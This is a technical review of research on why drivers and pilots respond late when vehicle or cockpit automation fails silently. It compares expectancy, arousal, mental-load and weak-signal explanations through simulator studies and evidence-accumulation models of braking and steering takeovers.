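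These studies have other limits as evidence about driving. Many tested one pilot flying alone, and two pilots would probably miss less. All took place in simulators. Very few reported pilots' response times, so the evidence is about missed events, whereas drivers whose automation fails often notice the failure but brake late.

### How well the model did

Wickens and colleagues ran the N-SEEV model 1,000 times for each of six conditions from the pooled studies. They set expectancy to 0 for a first event and to 0.2 for a later one. The model's miss rates correlated with the observed ones at r = .73. All six predictions were within 14 percentage points of the observed rate, and four were within 7.

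This is encouraging for a model built mainly on routine scanning and expected events, but with only six data points, a correlation this strong, positive or negative, would turn up by chance about one time in ten. The test was also not fully independent, because Wickens and colleagues also defend the 7.5-second limit on the grounds that it gave the best correlation with these same miss rates.

Even so, most models of pilot error have had no comparable test. In *Predicting Pilot Error in NextGen*, Wickens, Sebok and colleagues reviewed 17 attempts to model such errors. Only nine included data that could partly validate the model, and none had a true quantitative validation. The review cites the N-SEEV study as a successful exception, though the two papers share several authors.

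N-SEEV understated the effect of expectancy. It predicted a gap of about 10 points between first and later events outside the window, but the observed gap was 27. Wickens and colleagues offer two explanations. One is the confound with the highway display, and the observed gap does fall to about 10 points when the first events flown with that display are left out. The other is that a first failure may differ in kind from later ones. Until something goes wrong, a pilot may not be considering the possibility at all, and a small adjustment to an expectancy setting would not capture the change that follows.

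SEEV is a theory of where people look, so it has more difficulty explaining another result from the same studies. Pilots missed 36% of outside events with a head-up display, which projects flight information onto their view through the windscreen, and 27% without it. SEEV would predict the opposite, because pilots using the display are already looking outside. The display may have hidden some events, or pilots may have concentrated on the symbols and ignored the scene behind them. Either way, looking in the right direction was not enough to notice every event, and SEEV can't account for drivers who look straight at a hazard and still don't act.

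### How expectancy falls with experience

SEEV takes expectancy as an input and doesn't explain how people arrive at it. Laplace's rule of succession, from the 18th century, gives a simple benchmark. Suppose that someone starts with no idea how reliable a device is, treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and that each use is an independent trial. After n uses without a failure, the estimated chance of failure on the next use is

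1 / (n + 2)

The estimated chance of failure is 1 in 12 (about 8%) after ten flawless uses, 1 in 102 after 100 and 1 in 302 after 300. It never reaches zero, but it falls quickly at first, so a driver following the rule would lose most of their wariness within the first few trips.

We can also use the rule to work out how much one failure should matter. After 300 successes and then a failure, the estimate rises to 2 in 303, which is about double what it was but still well under 1%. If a single failure makes people much more watchful, as it seems to have done for pilots looking out of the window, they are probably doing more than adding one case to a count. They may have thought failure almost impossible beforehand, or they may have concluded afterwards that the device is now broken or, in a simulator, that the experimenter is causing failures on purpose.

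Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied how expectation develops over a longer period. Forty people flew a computer flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The automation's reliability was constant for some people, either high or low, and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others.

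After about 20 minutes, people using automation of constant reliability were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than people using automation of variable reliability. A simple count of failures doesn't predict this, because the constant condition included people whose automation was consistently poor and who had plenty of evidence that it failed. People may relax more because the failure rate is steady than because it is low. Senders's theory could explain this if the automation's reliability is treated as a signal, since a level that changes every ten minutes needs checking more often than one that never changes. A predictive processing explanation would be that constant reliability allows precise predictions.

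In a second experiment, participants had nothing to do except monitor. They detected failures very efficiently, whether reliability was constant or variable. This fits SEEV well, because people with only one thing to watch don't have to divide their visual attention, so their expectations have little influence on where they look.

These people met repeated failures, whereas drivers may go years without one. Molloy and Parasuraman's *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996) came closer to the driver's situation by having the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. Each participant did a simple monitoring task, a complex one by itself, or the complex one along with other tasks. In the simple task and the combined tasks, more people detected the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. Timing made no difference in the complex task by itself.

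A longer flawless run should lower anyone's expectation of failure, so expectancy alone would predict a decline in all three groups. SEEV fits the results better if we assume that low expectancy hurts performance only when other tasks compete for visual attention. That explains why performance declined when people had several tasks and held steady when they had only the complex one. It doesn't explain the decline in the simple task, where people had no reason to look elsewhere. Boredom seems a more natural explanation for that decline.

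People can also become worse monitors by getting out of the habit of acting. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a computer model that learns from experience and reproduces the difference between constant and variable reliability. It also notes that returning control to the operator from time to time is known to help prevent the decline in monitoring. Laplace's rule has trouble explaining this benefit, because manual control gives people no new evidence about how often the automation fails, so the benefit probably doesn't come from a more accurate estimate of the failure rate.

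### When automation does more of the work

The more a system does by itself, the less its operator needs to look at it. Sebok and Wickens describe the consequences with the lumberjack analogy, in which taller trees fall harder. They draw on a meta-analysis of 16 experiments that varied how much of the work the automation did. As the automation did more, routine performance improved, but people's awareness of the situation and their performance when the automation failed got worse.

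In one example, thirty-six highly trained participants operated a simulated robotic arm like the one on the International Space Station. They moved the arm manually, followed a recommended path on a display, or let an autopilot move it. More automation improved routine movements and reduced workload, but made participants worse at detecting and managing failures.

Sebok and Wickens modeled this in N-SEEV with two separate changes. The autopilot moved the arm more smoothly, so the display had a lower bandwidth and needed fewer looks even when everything was working. The operator also had a lower expectancy of failure. The predictions correlated with the results at .97, though across only three conditions. Similarly, an ACC system that holds a very steady gap could give the driver so little change to see that the driver looks less, regardless of how much they trust it.

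Researchers still disagree about whether the lumberjack pattern holds for professional operators in realistic settings. The pattern may also depend on what other help the operator has. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), a study of simulated air traffic control, concludes that a second, less powerful aid could help people when the main automation fails, but could make things worse if the second aid fails too.

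### Complacency or efficient looking?

Parasuraman and colleagues called poor monitoring of reliable automation "complacency". In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey later concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't eliminate it. Attention is central to their explanation.

The psychologist Neville Moray objected to the word "complacency". Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations, quotes a 2000 paper in which he and Toshiyuki Inagaki wrote: "To claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator". Moray reasoned that a person with several things to watch can't look at all of them all the time. The best strategy is to look at a reliable source only occasionally, and someone who follows it perfectly will still miss some failures, so a missed failure doesn't prove complacency.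 To prove it, a researcher would have to work out how often an ideal monitor would look and then show that the operator looked less often.

A simple calculation supports Moray. Suppose that each look costs g (in time taken from other work), failures occur at a rate of λ per second, and an unnoticed failure costs c for every second that it lasts. Someone who looks every T seconds will leave a failure unnoticed for T/2 seconds on average, so their total cost per second is

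g/T + λcT/2

This is lowest when T = √(2g/λc). If failures become 100 times rarer, the best interval between looks becomes ten times longer, and the average failure goes unnoticed for ten times as long. The operator's performance on each failure looks much worse, even though they are looking as often as they should.

Driving is different because the driver has a deadline. Suppose a failure causes a crash of cost C unless the driver looks within D seconds. Looking more often than every D seconds is then a waste. A driver who looks less often catches only a fraction D/T of failures, and their total cost per second is

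g/T + λC(1 − D/T) = λC + (g − λCD)/T

The driver should look every D seconds if λCD is greater than g, and never look if it is smaller. Checking every minute or so is never best, though it would be sensible for someone watching a slow industrial process. With a deadline of four seconds and one failure every 100 hours, looking is worthwhile as long as a crash is worse than giving up 90,000 glances at a phone, and nearly everyone would agree that it is. Moray's argument therefore justifies much less neglect in a car than in a control room, unless the driver has good reason to think that failures are extraordinarily rare.

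In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (2004), Bagheri and Jamieson tried to settle the question for the flight simulation task by calculating the best monitoring strategy and comparing it with published data. They found that the best strategy did not depend on the automation's reliability, so high reliability did not justify looking less in this task. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others, which seems to suggest complacency, but they became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson argue that this improvement doesn't fit complacency, presumably because growing trust should have made monitoring less efficient.

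## Explanations based on arousal, mental load and weak visual signals

A driver who fully expects the automation to fail can still respond late. An hour of watching may have made them less alert, a phone call may be taking up their attention, or the car may be drifting so gently that there is little to see at first. Researchers have used each of these possibilities to explain late responses, and each explanation makes predictions that expectancy accounts do not.

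### Passive fatigue and the vigilance decrement

People who watch for rare signals tend to miss more of them over time, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Supervising automation looks like a typical case, since the driver has to watch for rare, unpredictable events over long periods. Some researchers attribute the decline to passive fatigue, the tiredness that comes from a monotonous task with little to do. In their view, low arousal reduces the gain, so a supervising driver responds more slowly to the same looming. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues cite earlier research in which changes in gain accounted well for the effects of arousal on response times.

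In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) tested whether the vigilance decrement occurs in automated driving. Participants watched the road for hazards during a 40-minute simulated automated drive. They detected 30% fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), and their reactions slowed as the drive went on. Auto Dealer Today's *Study: Danger of Driverless Vehicles Grows With Time* (2019) reports a similar result from a follow-up study, in which drivers' ability to react to hazards that the automation couldn't detect fell by as much as 21% after 40 minutes.

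Expectation doesn't explain this decline very easily. Hazards were still appearing at the end of the drive, so the drivers had no obvious reason to think that they had stopped. (They may have started out expecting more hazards than there were, and then adjusted.)

It is less clear that low arousal was the cause. Participants rated the monitoring as demanding and stressful and found it hard to stay engaged, which suggests exhaustion from concentrating more than boredom. Drivers in either state would miss hazards, but an extra task might help a bored driver, whereas an exhausted one would need rest.

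Declines over time may not be due to automation either. Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues, who measured response times in four cars with Level 2 systems, note that earlier research found them in manual driving as well as in fully automated driving. Fatigue can explain why supervising drivers respond later than other drivers only if it builds up faster with automation.

There is also little direct evidence that fatigue delays takeovers. McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Computational Simulations of Behavior During Automated Driving Takeovers*, reviewed the research and judged the evidence insufficient. In one study they describe, drivers who felt drowsy took over no later but swerved harder afterward. However, most takeover research has alerted drivers with a takeover request, which may rouse a tired driver when a silent failure would not.

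If the arousal view is right, the delay should grow with time on task even when the driver gets no new reason to trust the automation. A break should shorten the delay, even though the driver learns nothing about the automation's reliability during it. Low arousal should also slow responses to events unrelated to the automation, such as an unexpected noise in the car.

Fatigue doesn't easily explain why the participants studied by Parasuraman and colleagues monitored automation worse when its reliability was constant than when it varied. They had all done the same tasks for the same length of time, so they should have been about equally tired. Variable automation may have been more interesting to watch, but other participants detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task and the work should have been most monotonous.

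### Failures that produce little to see

In 2015, Bobbie Seppelt and John Lee expressed the weak-signal explanation simply in a model of how drivers respond when adaptive cruise control (ACC) fails. They assumed that the driver brakes 1.5 seconds after time-to-collision falls to 4 seconds, when inverse tau reaches 0.25 per second.

If the van in the earlier example brakes at 3.5 m/s², the time-to-collision falls to 4 seconds after about 3.5 seconds, and the driver brakes after 5.0 seconds. If the van brakes at 2.5 m/s², the driver brakes after 6.0 seconds, and if it brakes at 4.5 m/s², after 4.3 seconds. The driver's response takes 1.5 seconds in every case, which is also the typical value Green gave for real surprises. The rest of the delay is the time the danger takes to become visible enough.

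Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues note that the rule gives only an average response time and makes no predictions for manual driving. The second limit is more serious here. If the van brakes and the driver's own car keeps its speed, a driver with ACC sees the same looming as a driver with CC but brakes later, so what drivers see can't explain the difference by itself.

As McDonald and colleagues describe it, Seppelt and Lee's full model includes the driver's belief about the automation's state as well as visual cues. In the model, a driver who correctly understands that state responds immediately to a takeover request, while one who wrongly thinks that ACC is working responds only when the looming or the time-to-collision has changed enough to notice. The visual threshold therefore matters because the driver has a false belief, which makes the model quite similar to an expectancy account.

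### Silent steering failures

*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) examined signal strength more systematically, using steering instead of braking. Twenty staff and students at the University of Leeds supervised a simulated car following a bend at about 18 mph. Partway through each 15-second trial, the automation began to steer slightly too much or too little, and the car drifted towards the edge of the road. The driver had to pull a paddle behind the wheel to take over, then steer back.

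The researchers defined the severity of a failure by how long the car would take to leave the road if the driver did nothing. Severities of 2.2, 4.7, 7.1 and 9.6 seconds came up repeatedly, and another 24 failures, ranging from 3.0 to 19.5 seconds, made the trials harder to predict. Each driver completed 192 trials, and the automation failed in every one, though sometimes only negligibly. A failure can't have surprised any driver after the first few minutes, so low expectancy is not a plausible reason for slow responses.

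Drivers still responded much more slowly to gentle failures. If F is the time available and M is the time left when the driver takes over, the average result without any extra task was

M = 0.33 + 0.36F

The response time is F − M, or 0.64F − 0.33, which is 1.1 seconds for the most severe of the repeated failures and 5.8 seconds for the gentlest. The second figure relies partly on the statistical model because some trials ended before the driver had responded. These drivers were looking ahead and waiting for a failure, though someone who saw only the 5.8 seconds might well have blamed complacency or distraction.

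If weak signals were the whole explanation, people would not be late to notice failures that are obvious at once. Learned expectations of looming would still allow a delay in those cases. In the earlier calculation, expecting an ACC to brake after one second delayed the driver by about 0.7 seconds, and this delay was almost the same whether the van braked at 2.5 or 4.5 m/s².

A weak signal also can't account for the first-failure effect among pilots, since the events they missed were clearly visible.

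### Fixed thresholds or accumulation

Seppelt and Lee's rule uses a fixed threshold, but drivers may instead add up evidence over time. Mole and colleagues found that M rose by 0.36 seconds for each extra second available. M would have stayed the same if drivers had taken over whenever the time left fell to a certain level, even with a fixed delay after that point. It would have risen by a full second if they had always responded after the same length of time. Mole and colleagues suggest that a small error lasting a long time adds up to as much as a large error lasting a short time, so drivers respond to gentle failures while there is less danger.

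In *Threshold versus Accumulator Frameworks of Manual Steering and Automation Takeover Initiation*, Goodridge, Billington and colleagues (2021) set out to test whether drivers respond when an error reaches a fixed threshold or when they have accumulated enough evidence of it over time. With a fixed threshold, drivers would respond at the same size of error however quickly it grew, while with accumulation they would respond at a larger error when it grew faster.

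To see why, suppose that an error grows at a steady rate r. After t seconds the error is rt, and the accumulated total is ½rt². If the driver responds when the total reaches c, then

t = √(2c/r) and error at response = √(2cr)

If the error grows four times as fast, the driver responds in half the time, when the error is twice as large. A driver who responded at a fixed error threshold would take a quarter of the time, and the error at the response would be the same size as before.

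In the first two experiments, 20 drivers steered towards lines that appeared intermittently on the ground at various positions and angles. *Steering is initiated based on error accumulation* (Goodridge, Mole and colleagues, 2022) later reported an experiment of this kind in full. The third experiment was closer to supervised driving. The automation failed silently at varying severities, and 50 drivers had to switch it off and steer to stay in their lane. In all three experiments, when the error grew faster, drivers responded sooner but at a larger error, and they steered more strongly. Goodridge and colleagues conclude that models of steering and of responses to silent failures should include evidence accumulation.

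The direction of this effect doesn't rule out every threshold, because an error keeps growing during any delay between reaching the threshold and responding. A driver who follows Seppelt and Lee's rule brakes at an inverse tau of about 0.60 when the van brakes gently and 0.73 when it brakes hard, although the threshold is 0.25 in both cases. A long fixed delay could therefore produce the same pattern as accumulation. The steering results from Mole and colleagues are harder to explain this way, at least if the threshold applies to the time left.

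Evidence accumulation is compatible with all the explanations of lateness, since expectation, fatigue and mental load could each slow it down. It also means that weak signals can delay the driver both by taking longer to appear and by then taking longer to add up.

### Mental load

A driver who is talking on the phone or thinking through a problem may have less capacity left to notice a failure. McDonald and colleagues describe a version of the accumulation model in which mental load slows the build-up of evidence, so the driver responds later to the same scene.

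Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019), in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns*, gave 30 drivers an additional task while they supervised a simulated car at 70 mph. Each driver completed two 12-minute drives with six failures in each. When the automation failed, it switched off and the steering shifted by 0.2 degrees, which the researchers had chosen because it was hard to notice. In one drive, participants read words aloud from roadside signs. In the other, they also searched for upward-pointing arrows on a touchscreen. They eventually noticed every failure in both drives, but with the arrows they took longer and left their lane more often. (The failures weren't perfectly silent, since a dashboard display showed that the automation was off.)

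The arrows took the drivers' eyes off the road, so looking away may have caused the delay. Mole and colleagues avoided this problem by using a listening task in half of their trials. Drivers heard a letter every 1 to 1.5 seconds, pressed a button for each target letter, and later reported how many targets they had heard. During this task, they took over with about 0.1 seconds less to spare, and their timing was about 10% more variable. Their initial steering correction was also about 12% smaller than without the task at the same level of danger. Expectancy accounts don't predict these effects, because listening for letters doesn't make a failure seem less likely.

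Mole and colleagues explain the effect with a hypothesis that Engström and others developed for manual driving. It holds that mental load impairs tasks that need deliberate control but not well-practised ones. Catching a silent failure is new to most people, so mental load makes it harder. The effect should shrink with practice, but real failures are probably too rare for drivers to get much practice.

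A tenth of a second is a small effect, consistent with the review by McDonald and colleagues, who conclude that non-handheld tasks have little or no effect on takeover time, while handheld tasks increase it considerably. Mental load also can't explain why drivers in the study by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues braked later with ACC than with CC, because neither drive included another task.

The load and arousal explanations predict opposite effects of a secondary task on a long drive. McDonald and colleagues note that secondary tasks can reduce the fatigue that driving causes. A phone call might slow a fresh driver slightly but help one who has been watching ACC for an hour. An experiment could test this by adding a listening task at different points in a long supervised drive. Mole and colleagues used 15-second trials, which were too short to show this benefit.

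### How often a late response would be too late

Small delays can still matter when there is little time to spare. Mole and colleagues built a probabilistic model to estimate how often drivers would fail to take over in time. The time left at takeover follows a bell curve, with an average given by the formula for M and a standard deviation of about 8% of the time available. The model also allows for differences between drivers. The researchers simulated many new drivers and counted a takeover as unsafe if less than half a second was left.

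For a failure that gave drivers two seconds, the model predicted unsafe outcomes 1.3% of the time without the listening task and 4.4% with it. For failures that gave them more than four seconds, the rates were about 0.5% and 1.5%.

Most of this risk comes from variation. In a two-second failure, a driver with average values would have 1.05 seconds left on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.16, and would have less than half a second left fewer than once in 1,000 times. The predicted rate is more than ten times higher because some drivers are slower or less consistent than average. But variation in the same driver from one trial to the next accounted for 61% of the variability in the predictions, compared with about 35% for differences between drivers.

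Failures with so little time to respond don't require an unusual road. If a car stops steering on a bend of radius R and carries straight on at speed v in a lane of width w, its centre reaches the edge of the lane after roughly

t = √(wR) / v

Suppose a car is in the middle of a lane 3.65 metres wide and travels straight on as the road bends. Its centre reaches the edge of the lane in 1.6 seconds at 60 mph on a rural bend with a radius of 500 metres, and in 2.7 seconds at 70 mph on a motorway bend with a radius of 2,000 metres.

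Mole and colleagues regard their predictions as a best case, because their drivers had no traffic to deal with, were looking ahead and had experienced many failures. However, the simulator provided no motion or engine sound, which may have made failures harder to notice. To explore the possible effect of surprise, they added one second to the response time, based on a meta-analysis of planned takeovers which estimated that drivers were about a second slower when they had not experienced a takeover before. With the extra second, the model predicted that the car would leave its lane in more than 75% of failures on these two bends.

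Nobody has shown that the same one-second delay applies to silent failures, so the 75% is only an illustration. But if the estimate is even roughly right, surprise delays drivers about ten times as much as the listening task did.

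## Expectation or arousal as the cause of late braking

Drivers who supervise ACC may brake late because they expected the car to slow by itself, or because an uneventful drive has made them less alert. Either cause can produce the same average delay, so researchers can't identify the cause from that average alone. In 2020, Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues built a mathematical model of each explanation, looked for a case where the models' predictions differed, and tested those predictions in their simulator study of silent ACC failures.

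### Two models of the same delay

Both models use the evidence accumulation equation and differ only in how ACC changes it.

In the looming prediction model, a driver using ACC subtracts the looming that a working ACC would have produced, and only the rest counts toward braking. The gain, k, is the same as with CC. Svärd and colleagues' equation already allowed for expected looming. Their example was a driver approaching a car stopped at a traffic light that is about to turn green, but they did not work out how much looming such a driver would expect. This is easier to work out with ACC because the system follows fixed rules.

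In the lower gain model, the driver expects no looming, so all of it counts as prediction error, but passive fatigue from monitoring the ACC has reduced the gain.

If m and the noise are zero, both models reduce to a simple rule about the gap. Let D be the actual gap and P the gap the driver expects. Inverse tau is the rate at which the natural logarithm of the gap falls, so subtracting expected looming from actual looming gives

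prediction error = d(ln P)/dt − d(ln D)/dt = d[ln(P/D)]/dt

The two gaps are equal when the van starts to brake, so the running total is k × ln(P/D), as in the earlier calculation. It reaches 1, and the driver brakes, when

D/P = e^(−1/k)

When Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues fitted the model to their CC data, the best value of k was 4.8. With that gain, the driver brakes when the actual gap is 81% of the expected one.

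To illustrate, suppose that both vehicles are travelling at 100 km/h with a headway of 2.5 seconds, or 69.4 metres, and the van brakes at 3.5 m/s². If the car keeps its speed, the gap after t seconds is

D = 69.4 − ½ × 3.5 × t²

A driver with CC does not expect the gap to shrink, so P stays at 69.4 metres. The driver brakes when the gap has shrunk by 19%, or 13.1 metres, which happens after √(2 × 13.1 / 3.5) = 2.7 seconds.

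A driver with ACC expects the gap to shrink somewhat. The ACC in the study kept a constant headway in seconds, and 2.5 seconds is a shorter distance at a lower speed. If the ACC held this headway exactly, the expected gap would always be 2.5 times the car's own speed. The gap changes at the van's speed minus the car's speed, so

dP/dt = (V − at) − P/h

where V is the initial speed (27.8 m/s), a is the van's deceleration and h is the headway. The solution is

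P = h(V − at) + ah²(1 − e^(−t/h))

After 3.9 seconds, P is 52.6 metres and the actual gap is 42.8 metres, which is 81% of P. The driver therefore brakes about 1.2 seconds later than with CC, although their gain has not changed.

The lower gain model instead produces a delay by reducing the gain, which was fitted at 1.6 with ACC, a third of its value with CC. At that gain, the modelled driver waits until the gap has shrunk to 54% of its original length, which takes 4.3 seconds.

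All these times are illustrations, because the fitted models included noise and a small positive m (0.025).

### Why harder braking separates the models

The same equations give these results for the three rates of braking at which the ACC failed in the study:

| Van's deceleration | Braking time with CC | Extra delay with ACC: looming prediction | Extra delay with ACC: lower gain |
|---|---|---|---|
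| 3.0 m/s² | 2.95 s | 1.22 s | 1.69 s |
| 3.5 m/s² | 2.73 s | 1.18 s | 1.56 s |
| 4.0 m/s² | 2.56 s | 1.15 s | 1.46 s |

In the lower gain model, drivers with either system brake when the gap has shrunk to a fixed fraction of its original length. The time they take to start braking is proportional to 1/√a, where a is the van's deceleration. When a rises from 3.0 to 4.0 m/s², this time falls by 13% with both CC and ACC, so the difference between them also falls by 13%.

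In the looming prediction model, harder braking by the lead vehicle also changes what the driver expects. Even a working ACC would let the gap shrink faster, so the driver expects part of the extra looming. The braking time falls by only 11% with ACC, but because it starts out longer, it falls by about as many seconds as it does with CC. The delay with ACC relative to CC therefore hardly changes.

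Only the lower gain model therefore predicts that the delay will clearly shrink as the van brakes harder. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of using ACC rather than CC depends on how hard the van brakes.

### The simulator study

Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues analysed data from 49 drivers, none of whom used ACC in their regular car. They had excluded another five, mostly because of technical problems. Each participant drove for about 25 minutes with CC and then, after a short break, for about as long with ACC, following a white van at 100 km/h in a moving-base simulator.

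The van braked six times in each drive, about two and a half minutes apart. It always braked where the road narrowed to one lane with a barrier on the left, so drivers could not easily steer around it. With CC, drivers had to brake every time. The ACC slowed the car in four of the six events but did nothing in the third and sixth. In those two events, the van braked at 3.0, 3.5 or 4.0 m/s², depending on which of three groups the driver was in. It braked at the same rate in the third and sixth events of the CC drive, so the two drives could be compared fairly.

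Drivers braked later with ACC than with CC, and later when the van braked more gently. Both models predict these results. The interaction between the two factors was not significant (p = .17), which Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues treat as tentative support for the looming prediction model. They also note that the delay with ACC shrank somewhat when the van braked harder, as the lower gain model predicts.

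This result is weak evidence against the lower gain model. In the illustration, going from 3.0 to 4.0 m/s² shortens the delay by 0.23 seconds in the lower gain model and by 0.07 seconds in the looming prediction model. The test therefore had to detect a difference of about 0.16 seconds between groups of roughly 16 people, whose braking times varied a lot. It could easily have missed a real interaction of that size.

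### The first failure and the second

Drivers braked later at the first ACC failure than at the second, but their braking times in the same two events with CC did not differ significantly. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues suggest that this first-failure effect occurred because, after one failure, drivers already expected that the ACC might not work.

The ACC's record during the drive would not have changed a neutral observer's estimate of its chance of failure much. Before the first failure, drivers had seen it handle two braking events, so Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 in 4 chance of failure. Before the second, they had seen four successes and one failure, which gives 2 in 7. The improvement from the first failure to the second makes more sense if drivers arrived believing that ACC works reliably, perhaps from the manual or from what they knew about cars, and the first failure shook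 that belief.

In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) found that ACC users' reactions to a failure depended on their mental model of the system but not on how much they trusted it. After the failure, their mental model was more accurate but their trust had not changed, so drivers can apparently learn that ACC sometimes fails to brake without coming to distrust it in general.

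Arousal could also explain the first-failure effect, since a near-collision is likely to make a driver more alert. That alertness would have had to last about seven and a half minutes, during which the ACC handled two more events without trouble. This is possible, but fatigue from monitoring should have been building up over the same period.

Experiencing one failure also seems to have removed only a small part of the delay. The difference between ACC and CC explained 88% of the variation left after setting other effects aside, while the extra improvement with ACC from the first failure to the second explained only 11%. The looming prediction model implies that drivers who had stopped expecting the ACC to brake would have braked about as early as with CC. Since most of the delay remained, they may still have partly expected it to work.

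### Which model fitted better

Before the study, Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues made predictions using the gain of 2.7 from the five earlier studies of manual driving. They also chose a gain of 1.1 for the lower gain model so that its braking times would roughly match those of the looming prediction model. The predicted times were 0.7 to 0.9 seconds too long. The most likely reason is that these drivers were ready for the van to brake because they had repeatedly seen it do so, always in the same kind of place.

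The researchers then refitted the models, using only the first event at these rates of braking in each drive. They fitted the looming prediction model's gain to the CC data and kept it for ACC, changing only what the driver expected. This model predicted the average ACC braking times fairly well, although they had not fitted it to any of those times. They had to fit a new gain to the ACC data for the lower gain model.

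To compare the models they used the Akaike Information Criterion (AIC), which is lower for a better model:

AIC = 2 × (number of fitted parameters) − 2 × ln(likelihood)

AIC combines a model's likelihood, the probability of the observed data under the model, with a penalty of 2 points for each fitted parameter. Lower scores are better. The lower gain model scored 260.4 and the looming prediction model 266.4, so by the usual conversion, e^(6/2), the data support the lower gain model about 20 times as strongly. This comparison already accounts for the lower gain model's extra parameter.

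The lower gain model's advantage seems to come mainly from the spread of the braking times, which was wider with ACC than with CC. Both models predicted too narrow a spread, but the looming prediction model did worse. Dividing the noise in the running total by how fast the total rises gives a rough estimate of the spread. With the fitted noise and a van braking at 3.5 m/s², the standard deviation of braking times is about 0.3 seconds for CC. For ACC, it is about 0.35 seconds in the looming prediction model and 0.5 in the lower gain model. When the gain is low, the total approaches the threshold more slowly, so noise has more influence on when it gets there.

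However, the looming prediction model was at a disadvantage because it assumed that every driver knew exactly how the ACC behaved and fully expected it to work. Real drivers had seen it handle only a few events and must have differed in what they expected. In the illustration, a driver who expects nothing from the ACC brakes after 2.7 seconds and one who fully relies on it brakes after 3.9, so a mixed group would vary more than the model allows. Late responses also tend to vary more in general. Mole and colleagues found that drivers' timing varied more in the gentler steering failures, to which they responded more slowly.

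The better AIC therefore shows that the looming prediction model is an incomplete description of a group of drivers. It is much weaker evidence that arousal caused the delay, as Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues acknowledge. The successful prediction of the averages is probably more informative, because it could easily have failed.

### What the drivers reported

After the study, the 49 drivers answered a questionnaire about what had first alerted them to a failure. Twenty-seven said the ACC had not done what they expected, such as starting to brake. Another 12 had noticed the gap shrinking more than they expected. One driver described a failure that had not happened, and nine had not noticed any failure.

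Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues take these answers as support for the looming prediction model. The answers fit it, but they would probably have looked similar if low arousal had caused the delay. A drowsy driver who eventually noticed that the car wasn't slowing would also report that. The question mentions a failure, which prompts people to describe what the ACC should have done. Drivers also answered it after both failures, when they had had time to work out what had happened.

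The nine who noticed no failure are harder to interpret. They seem to have braked both times anyway, because the analysis of braking times covers all 49 drivers. They may have thought the van was braking too hard for the ACC to handle, or braked because the gap looked too small. Either way, drivers can respond to a failure in time without recognising it as one. This is compatible with the looming prediction model, in which the error that triggers braking need not be conscious, but it means the questionnaire can't be a reliable guide to what made drivers brake.

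Some drivers mentioned the feeling of deceleration, which neither model includes. One wrote, "I didn't feel or hear the car decelerate". In the illustration, an ACC that holds its headway exactly would be slowing the car by about 1.2 m/s² one second after the van starts to brake. Actual and expected looming are still almost the same at that point (0.052 and 0.042 per second), so a driver who noticed the missing deceleration could have detected the failure well before it was visible.

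### Whether a lower gain means lower arousal

Even if the lower-gain model had clearly performed best, we could not conclude that the drivers were less alert, because arousal is only one of the things that could change the gain.

Expectation could also delay braking. Suppose that a driver with ACC isn't drowsy and keeps the CC gain of 4.8, but wants three times as much evidence before stepping in because they expect the ACC to deal with the van. The driver brakes when 4.8 × ln(69.4/D) reaches 3, which is when 1.6 × ln(69.4/D) reaches 1. The average braking time is therefore the same as in the lower gain model, apart from small effects of noise. But by the same rough calculation as before, the standard deviation would be about 0.2 seconds instead of 0.5, unless drivers also varied in how much evidence they wanted.

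Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Knowing When to Move*, a review of accumulation models of behaviour in traffic, that when a model has only one possible response, such as braking, prior expectation can affect the distance to the threshold or other parameters, including the rate of accumulation. Dinparastdjadid (2020), in *Modeling Drivers' Takeover from Conditional Automation*, gives an example in which different combinations of parameters produce similar takeover times. *Is trust a belief, observation, or state*, a later modelling study, found that drivers' trust in automation was mainly related to parameters that affect how fast evidence accumulates, so slow accumulation could be a sign of trust rather than fatigue.

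The CC results may reflect the same problem. The gain was 2.7 in the earlier studies of surprised drivers and 4.8 in this one, where drivers knew that the van kept braking. The studies also differed in other ways, such as speed and vehicle type, but expecting the van to brake probably accounts for some of the increase. If so, expectation affects the gain even in manual driving.

Nobody measured the drivers' arousal, so it is also unclear whether it fell. The first failure came at the third event of the ACC drive, after less than ten minutes of following the van. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues accept that this may have been too short to lower arousal. In the lower gain model, the gain has to drop by two-thirds in that time.

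Evidence from real roads is mixed on whether automation lowers arousal. Lohani, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands Between Manual and Partially Automated Driving*, compared the two kinds of driving in 71 people, who drove four partially automated vehicles. They found no difference in heart rate or in their measures of mental demand. However, *A Review of Psychophysiological Measures to Assess Cognitive States in Real-World Driving* cites an on-road study in which drivers had a lower heart rate in a semi-automated Tesla than when they drove manually, and another study in which heart rate fell as people drove for three hours without a break. That fall is compatible with passive fatigue on long trips, but it doesn't help explain a delay after ten minutes.

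### Other weaknesses of the comparison

All the drivers used CC first, so by the time they used ACC, the van had already braked in front of them six times, and they had dealt with it themselves every time. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues think this primed the drivers, so the true delay may be longer. But the fixed order also means that anything that slows people down over a session, such as boredom with the simulator, would have affected the ACC drive more. It would be useful to compare these drivers with others who first encountered the braking van while using ACC.

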